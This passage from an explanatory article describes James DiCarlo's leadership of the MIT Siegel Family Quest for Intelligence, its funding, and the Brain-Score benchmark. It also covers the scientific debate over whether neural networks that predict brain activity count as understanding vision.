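The missions share tools that the Quest calls platforms. Brain-Score, a public platform, ranks models by how well they match recorded brain activity and behavior. A competition held after its 2024 upgrade showed large gaps in how well current models account for the ventral visual stream. The Intelligence Observatory is building software to give the same psychological tests to people and models. The Cognitive Compute platform develops programs that reason with probabilities. Its researchers hope to match human intelligence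 with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning needs.

DiCarlo shares the leadership with Roy; Tenenbaum, the director of science; and Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist who is director of research. MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's *Leadership* also lists Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of the College of Computing, and Poggio, the scientific advisor.

### Money and the Siegel gift

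The Quest spent $3.3 million in the year to June 2021 and $4.9 million in the year to June 2025. It also hosts a research program funded by the insurer Liberty Mutual, which accounted for about $2 million of research in each of those years. In 2025 the Quest's corporate engagement manager position was vacant, and DiCarlo wrote that he hoped to hire someone to expand its work with companies.

The Quest's most important donor is David Siegel, a computer scientist who earned his doctorate at MIT in 1991 and later co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma. Siegel supported the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines and was among the first donors to the Quest. By 2021 he had given $10 million for research missions. MIT first held this money in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, then moved it to the College of Computing in April 2021, the month DiCarlo stepped down as department head.

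A second large gift, from the Siegel Family Endowment, led MIT to rename the organization the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence (SQI) in 2025. MIT did not give the amount in its announcement. The gift came at a useful time because National Science Foundation funding for the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines ended that August after 12 years. According to MIT Better World's *At MIT, a Continued Commitment to Understanding Intelligence*, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, said that without Siegel's support the research community around the Quest "might never have formed." She was thanking a donor who also sits on MIT's governing board, but his recorded gifts do go back to the early years.

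In September 2026 MIT named Siegel an Innovation Fellow for the 2026–27 academic year. He will work with the College of Computing on how AI can speed up scientific discovery, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (2026). DiCarlo still directs the Quest, and Siegel's fellowship does not include a post there.

### An AI laboratory or a study of human intelligence?

When MIT publicized the Quest's new name in January 2026, DiCarlo said, "Fundamentally, we're not an AI effort." He called it "a human intelligence effort using the tools of engineering" and said it would also produce useful tools for AI. Yet the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's *Our Vision* states its aim as understanding both how brains produce intelligence and how artificial systems can replicate it.

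The Quest's emphasis has shifted somewhat since he became director. In 2021 he described the science of natural intelligence and the building of artificial intelligence as "interlocked aspects" of a single challenge. The Quest's mission statement that year called for theories of "natural intelligence," which includes that of animals. The current version calls for theories of human intelligence and for models that researchers can compare with the neural mechanisms behind it. Both versions include the aim of replicating intelligence in machines.

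David Stephen, a commentator on brain science, rejected DiCarlo's description in an opinion piece for *Irish Tech News*, *The MIT Siegel Family Quest [SQI] is for AI, not Human Intelligence*. He argued that any organization that claims to study human intelligence but also talks about improving AI is just another AI laboratory. He thought a serious effort would rule out benefits to AI for as long as possible, because researchers could otherwise count better machines as progress without explaining anything about the brain. He also complained that MIT's announcement contained no hypothesis about how the brain produces intelligence.

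The worry about what counts as progress is reasonable, but Stephen's rule is too strict. A network that predicts the activity of neurons is a hypothesis about the brain even if an engineer later finds a use for it. DiCarlo's laboratory had published and tested such hypotheses for more than a decade. In the article, Stephen offers his own theory about sets of electrical and chemical signals as an alternative, but no experiments. His view is one commentator's opinion, not evidence of how neuroscientists in general regard the Quest.

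A better way to decide is to look at how the researchers judge success. In one project in the embodied intelligence mission, on which DiCarlo collaborates, a person or a robot must find an object hidden behind others by moving them out of the way. They could build a three-dimensional mental picture of the scene and work out where the object could fit, or they could rely on learned habits about what to move. The two strategies should lead to different errors and reaction times, and to different results in unfamiliar scenes. The researchers are testing people in virtual reality and comparing them with programs that use each strategy. The comparison could reveal how people solve the problem even if neither program is much use in a robot.

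Other work at the Quest has its own engineering goals. The team behind Cognitive Compute lists its aims for AI separately from its aims for the study of natural intelligence, and its members have founded companies to sell applications of their software. Roy, the head of systems engineering, said in January 2026 that researchers are "extremely good" at picking tasks that suit their models' current abilities, but need to get better at choosing tasks that reveal something about natural intelligence. DiCarlo's description of the Quest as "not an AI effort" fits the perception mission and much of the Quest's other work, but it is too sweeping because the Quest also builds AI for its own sake.

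### Honors

Most of DiCarlo's early awards were meant to support a young researcher. He received a Sloan fellowship and a Pew award in 2002, the year he arrived at MIT. The biographical sketch *James J. DiCarlo M.D., Ph.D* gives the dates of the first three awards below. In 2012, MIT mentioned the Surdna award and the teaching prize but did not say when he received them.

| Date | Honor | What it recognizes or supports |
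|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship | Promising researchers early in their careers |
| 2002–2006 | Pew Scholar in the Biomedical Sciences | Early-career biomedical research |
| 2006–2009 | McKnight Scholar Award | Early-career neuroscience |
| By 2012 | Surdna Research Foundation Award | Research |
| By 2012 | MIT School of Science Prize for Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching | Teaching |
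| 2023 | Election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Distinction in his field, neuroscience |
| 2024 | Brain Research Foundation Scientific Innovations Award | A new research project |
| 2025 | Golden Brain Award, Minerva Foundation | Contributions to the study of vision and the brain |

The Pew award supported work on the question he has studied ever since. His working hypothesis, given in Pew Charitable Trusts' *James J. DiCarlo, M.D., Ph.D*, is an early form of the untangling account that he and Cox published five years later.

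The 2024 award is a grant for a more speculative project that extends the laboratory's work on images designed to drive chosen neurons. According to the Brain Research Foundation's *Using Computer Models of the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Processing*, the team wants to know whether such images can also influence brain regions that regulate emotion. Patients with anxiety or depression might one day view a sequence of these images at a prescribed frequency as a treatment. The researchers were still testing the idea in animals when the foundation described the project.

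The Golden Brain is a prize for work already done. The Minerva Foundation, a charity in Berkeley, California, that promotes research on the visual brain, has given it to one scientist a year since 1985. Past winners make the nominations, according to the foundation's *The Golden Brain Awards*, so the award reflects the opinion of other specialists. Maunsell, DiCarlo's mentor at Baylor, won it in 2020.

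## DiCarlo's view of understanding and AI, and the objections to it

DiCarlo thinks that understanding vision means finding a working model that reproduces it. In a 2023 podcast interview with GV, a venture capital firm, he argued that the brain achieves everything it does because "there's a machine in there." He concluded that some machine could therefore emulate what people do, and that the scientist's job is to work out which one.

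DiCarlo uses "machine" to mean a model that runs on a computer and makes predictions, as opposed to "words on a page." There are infinitely many possible models, and each is a hypothesis about the brain. Researchers compare models with data and keep those that fit best. AI helps this search by providing candidates, because neuroscientists can test networks that engineers built for other purposes.

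DiCarlo wants a model to explain, predict and control: to organize existing data, get the results of new experiments right, and make it possible to do things like repair a broken system. He described his procedure in a 2018 Reddit question session, archived as Chandrakasan, Rus and DiCarlo's *We see an opportunity to achieve a deeper understanding of intelligence* (2023). Researchers optimize a model to fit all the available data, collect more data, and optimize again. He would call the model that eventually emerges "a form of 'understanding'."

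In the interview, he gave a calculation that shows why he wants models that run on a computer. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels, and if each is either black or white, there are 2^40,000 possible images. That number has about 12,000 digits, while the number of protons in the universe, by his figure, has about 80. No laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of these images. A model that runs makes a prediction for all of them, while a theory in words usually covers only the kinds of images its author had in mind.

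He accepts that the model will leave things out. Current networks omit most of the structure of a real neuron, and he also named three larger differences from the brain: the lack of feedback, the identical copies of each filter, and the way the networks learn. He thinks the identical copies matter little in practice but regards the role of feedback as an open question.

### Is a model that predicts and controls an understanding?

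DiCarlo told GV that he used to present networks that matched the visual system well, expecting his colleagues to be excited. Some responded, in effect, "that's not an understanding." He decided they were right in a way, and that he needed to show what such a model was good for.

His answer was to imagine a perfect digital copy of the visual system that had none of the elegance of Newton's mechanics. If someone lost their eyes, a device might restore sight by sending signals directly into the brain, and its designers could use the copy to work out which signals to send. McCarthy describes early work toward this goal, in which DiCarlo's team used light to turn neurons on and off at the top levels of the visual system and studied how perception changed. DiCarlo wants the models to eventually extend down to molecules, so that they can also guide the design of drugs and genetic treatments.

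The most detailed criticism of this approach is *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and 12 coauthors. They argued that researchers should build models to explain experimental results and stop competing over who makes the best predictions. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries, including one from DiCarlo and six coauthors. Bowers and his coauthors then answered the commentaries.

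In that answer, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues pointed out that even a network that predicted perfectly would not show a scientist how it made its predictions. They also argued that a theory can explain a great deal without predicting much, as Darwin's theory of evolution does.

DiCarlo had already rejected part of this argument. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), with DiCarlo as senior author, doubted that a model of something as complex as the brain has to be simple or immediately explainable. In their view, the important thing is that data can prove it wrong. In the GV interview, DiCarlo cited Michael Strevens's argument in *The Knowledge Machine* that people naturally prefer beautiful theories but science advances through the less appealing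 work of matching theories to data. He is happy for others to pursue beautiful theories, since these may inspire new models, as long as someone tests them.

The two sides mean different things by "explain." For DiCarlo, a model explains data if it organizes them, whereas Bowers and his coauthors want to know which features of an image cause the response, and why. In the laboratory's 2019 experiment, a network designed images that drove chosen V4 neurons. This is good evidence of control, and it shows that the network had captured something real about how those neurons respond to images, but it does not show that the network's intermediate steps are the same as the brain's.

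This research aims to restore sight but has not yet done so. DiCarlo said there would be "no way" to do it without this kind of understanding. That is probably too strong, because engineers could find some of the right signals by trial and error with a patient. A trial comparing devices tuned that way with devices tuned by a model would show whether the model is useful, but not whether a useful model counts as understanding, which depends partly on how the word is defined.

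DiCarlo's kind of model could still lead to the kind of explanation the critics want. Researchers can cut any connection in a network and see what changes, which they cannot do in a brain. If this led to a short account of what one part of the network does, they could test the account by disturbing the corresponding part of a monkey's brain. If the account correctly predicted the result, it would be an explanation in both the critics' sense and DiCarlo's.

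### How Brain-Score computes a score

Brain-Score is DiCarlo's attempt to organize the search for models publicly. Schrimpf and colleagues compared vision research to people who each examine one part of an elephant, because laboratories built separate models of separate experiments and nobody tested one model against all the results. To enter Brain-Score, a model must take images as input, consist of neuron-like parts assigned to particular brain areas, and be able to attempt the same tasks as the people and animals in the experiments.

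Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) describe the scoring in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. For IT cortex, they used recordings from 168 electrodes in monkeys that viewed 2,560 images. The software gives the same images to the network and takes the activity of the layer assigned to IT. As in the laboratory's 2014 study, a regression links this activity to the responses at each electrode. The software fits the regression to 90 percent of the images, then calculates the correlation between prediction and recording for the other 10 percent, and repeats this process for a total of ten runs.

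Because a neuron's responses fluctuate, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, and the score has to allow for this. In an invented example, an experimenter shows a monkey all the images twice, and the two sets of responses from one electrode have a correlation of 0.64. If each set consists of the neuron's true responses plus unrelated noise of the same size, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8, with either set. A real model that reaches 0.6 therefore gets a corrected score of

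$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.64}} = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75$$

Squaring this gives 0.56, so the model predicts 56 percent of the explainable variance, the measure that the laboratory used in its 2014 study.

There are similar tests for V1, V2 and V4. A behavioral test uses 240 images to measure whether the model confuses the same objects that primates do. Gokce and Schrimpf averaged the five results to get an overall score.

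### Does a high score mean that a model works like the brain?

Bowers and colleagues argued that a network could predict the brain while working quite differently. They gave the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two have almost nothing in common inside.

They described their own experiments in which this seemed to happen. They added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, and the patch's position indicated what kind of object the photograph showed. A network learned to classify the photographs by the patches. They then compared the network with recordings from monkeys' IT cortex, using a measure of whether two systems treat the same images as similar. For some placements of the patches, the network matched IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. In unpublished work with Brain-Score's regression method,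 networks of this kind also predicted IT activity much better when the images contained the patches.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the score as proof of a shared mechanism. But a shortcut to the object's category cannot explain everything, because the laboratory's 2014 network predicted IT responses better than the category labels alone did.

Bowers and colleagues also had practical complaints. At the time, Brain-Score's tests for IT cortex relied on five studies that used a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Rankings also depended heavily on which data were used. One network scored 0.783 on one V1 test, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110.

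They also objected that Brain-Score averages away the most informative results. One of its behavioral data sets came from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions, to test how much networks rely on shape. People who see a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin call it a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. A single average over all the images cannot reveal this difference.

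DiCarlo, Yamins and five coauthors replied in *Let's move forward* (2023). They wrote that no current network is a perfect model of vision, but that the critics had offered nothing better. They opposed building a separate model for each psychological effect, since such models cover almost none of the possible images. They also began turning the experiments the critics had cited into Brain-Score tests. The first test was based on a study by Baker and Elder of how people use the overall arrangement of a shape. DiCarlo and colleagues found that some networks matched people on this test as closely as the noise in the human data allowed.

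Bowers and colleagues welcomed the new test but noted that all four networks they listed from Baker and Elder's original study had failed it. Both results can be true, because more than 200 networks had entered Brain-Score by then. The critics' stronger objection was that DiCarlo's reply did not address their main point, that a network might predict the data for the wrong reasons.

The critics were less convincing about alternatives to neural networks. One of their examples, a model called JIM, accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together, but it recognizes only simple line drawings, not photographs, so nobody can compare it with the networks on most of Brain-Score's data. DiCarlo's claim that networks are the leading models is therefore reasonable for photographs but much weaker for the effects that psychologists study with simpler images.

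Some of the networks' faults may be temporary. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann (2023) observed that networks used to rely on texture but some now rely on shape much as people do. He also listed many psychological tests that networks still failed. Engineers could fix the texture problem because a controlled experiment had identified it, which supports the critics' case for such experiments.

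By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. DiCarlo and his coauthors accepted that Brain-Score can include any pattern of behavior from a psychology experiment. The critics were building MindSet, a collection of controlled tests for networks. A test combining the two approaches could measure how much a model's answers change when an experimenter alters one feature, such as the outline or the texture, and compare that with the change in people's and monkeys' answers.

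The scoring method also needs testing. The subtitle of *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) is "When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One." To find out how often that happens, researchers can generate data from a known network, treat it as if it came from the brain, and check whether the method ranks that network first.

### Do better vision models still match the brain better?

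In 2014, the networks that recognized objects best also predicted IT cortex best. If that had remained true, neuroscientists could have waited for engineers to improve their models. But in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) warned that networks were using less human-like strategies as they became larger and more accurate.

Gokce and Schrimpf investigated this by training more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size, design and training images. Schrimpf helped to create Brain-Score with DiCarlo, so the result does not come from a critic of the approach. They fitted two curves, in which *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations:

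$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

As *C* grows, the last term in each equation shrinks toward zero, so the neural score levels off at 0.48 and the behavioral score approaches a perfect 1. By these equations, though, halving the behavioral score's remaining distance from 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

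Larger models and more data improved predictions of IT cortex more than predictions of earlier visual areas, but the overall neural score still leveled off. It also leveled off when the networks learned without category labels. The test itself could be part of the reason, since a regression fitted to about 2,300 images may not find the best match between a network and an electrode. But the result is consistent with the slow progress in predicting individual neurons that Kar and DiCarlo described in 2023.

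These results from Brain-Score itself give the critics' argument some support. If behavior keeps becoming more human while the neural match stays the same, a network can give human answers without becoming more like the brain internally. The results also support DiCarlo's practice of measuring both, because a test of behavior alone would not have shown the difference.

### Should AI copy the brain?

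One of GV's hosts asked DiCarlo whether studying AI might teach us as little about the brain as studying airplanes teaches us about birds. DiCarlo replied that early research on flight did draw on birds, but that a vet who knew only about the Boeing 747 could not help an injured bird. Similarly, he said, AI that works nothing like a brain could be very capable but no help with mental health or education.

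This is a good argument for studying brains, but it does not show that engineers should copy them. DiCarlo acknowledged this when he said that the goals of AI technology can differ from his own. He wants models close to human biology because he wants to help people, and an engineer may not have that reason.

DiCarlo made a separate argument that the brain can also improve AI, most fully in the 2018 session with Chandrakasan and Rus. He said nobody knows whether engineers would reach human-level AI faster on their own or with guidance from the brain and mind. But evolution has had millions of years to find good solutions, so he saw the brain as a potentially huge shortcut. He even said that studying the brain was "guaranteed" to lead to new network designs.

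The obvious objection is that leading AI systems have advanced without being fitted to brain data. DiCarlo himself said in the McGovern Institute's *Tidying up deep neural networks* that the best networks "have started to drift away from brain architecture." His laboratory responded with a shallower, more brain-like network that still performed surprisingly well. This showed that engineers could simplify their designs, but it did not show that they needed to.

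Machine vision took its layered design from neuroscience, though much of its later improvement came from engineering. Kar and DiCarlo trace the networks that transformed the field after 2012 to earlier models based on the ventral visual stream, but they also credit faster computers and larger collections of images.

Gokce and Schrimpf's results suggest that guidance from the brain may still help when training images are scarce. With few images, networks with convolution or feedback resembled primates more closely than other designs did, but the other designs caught up when given enough images. There is also some evidence that copying the early visual areas makes networks behave more like people. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) cites several such studies, including one from 2020 that DiCarlo coauthored. In the paper's own tests, a classifier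 that used a layer modeled on V2 performed best on unfamiliar kinds of images and agreed most with people's choices. These gains are useful, but they concern image recognition and fall far short of showing that the brain offers a faster route to AI in general.

In January 2026, DiCarlo predicted that the next decade would bring even greater advances in understanding human intelligence than the last had brought in AI. According to MIT Better World, he said these advances would "reshape what we call AI" and lead to AI that works "a lot better in a human world." He was speaking as the head of an institute celebrating a large gift, and he did not say what the change would look like. A fair test would be whether future leading AI systems perform worse without a mechanism that researchers first found in the brain. Researchers could look for early signs by comparing brain-guided and ordinary networks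 trained with the same data and computing power.

DiCarlo also said in 2018 that AI guided by the brain would be "safer," but he did not explain why. When a participant asked about warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom that AI could threaten humanity, Rus and Chandrakasan answered, but DiCarlo did not. His one remark is not enough to attribute a position on AI risk or regulation to him.
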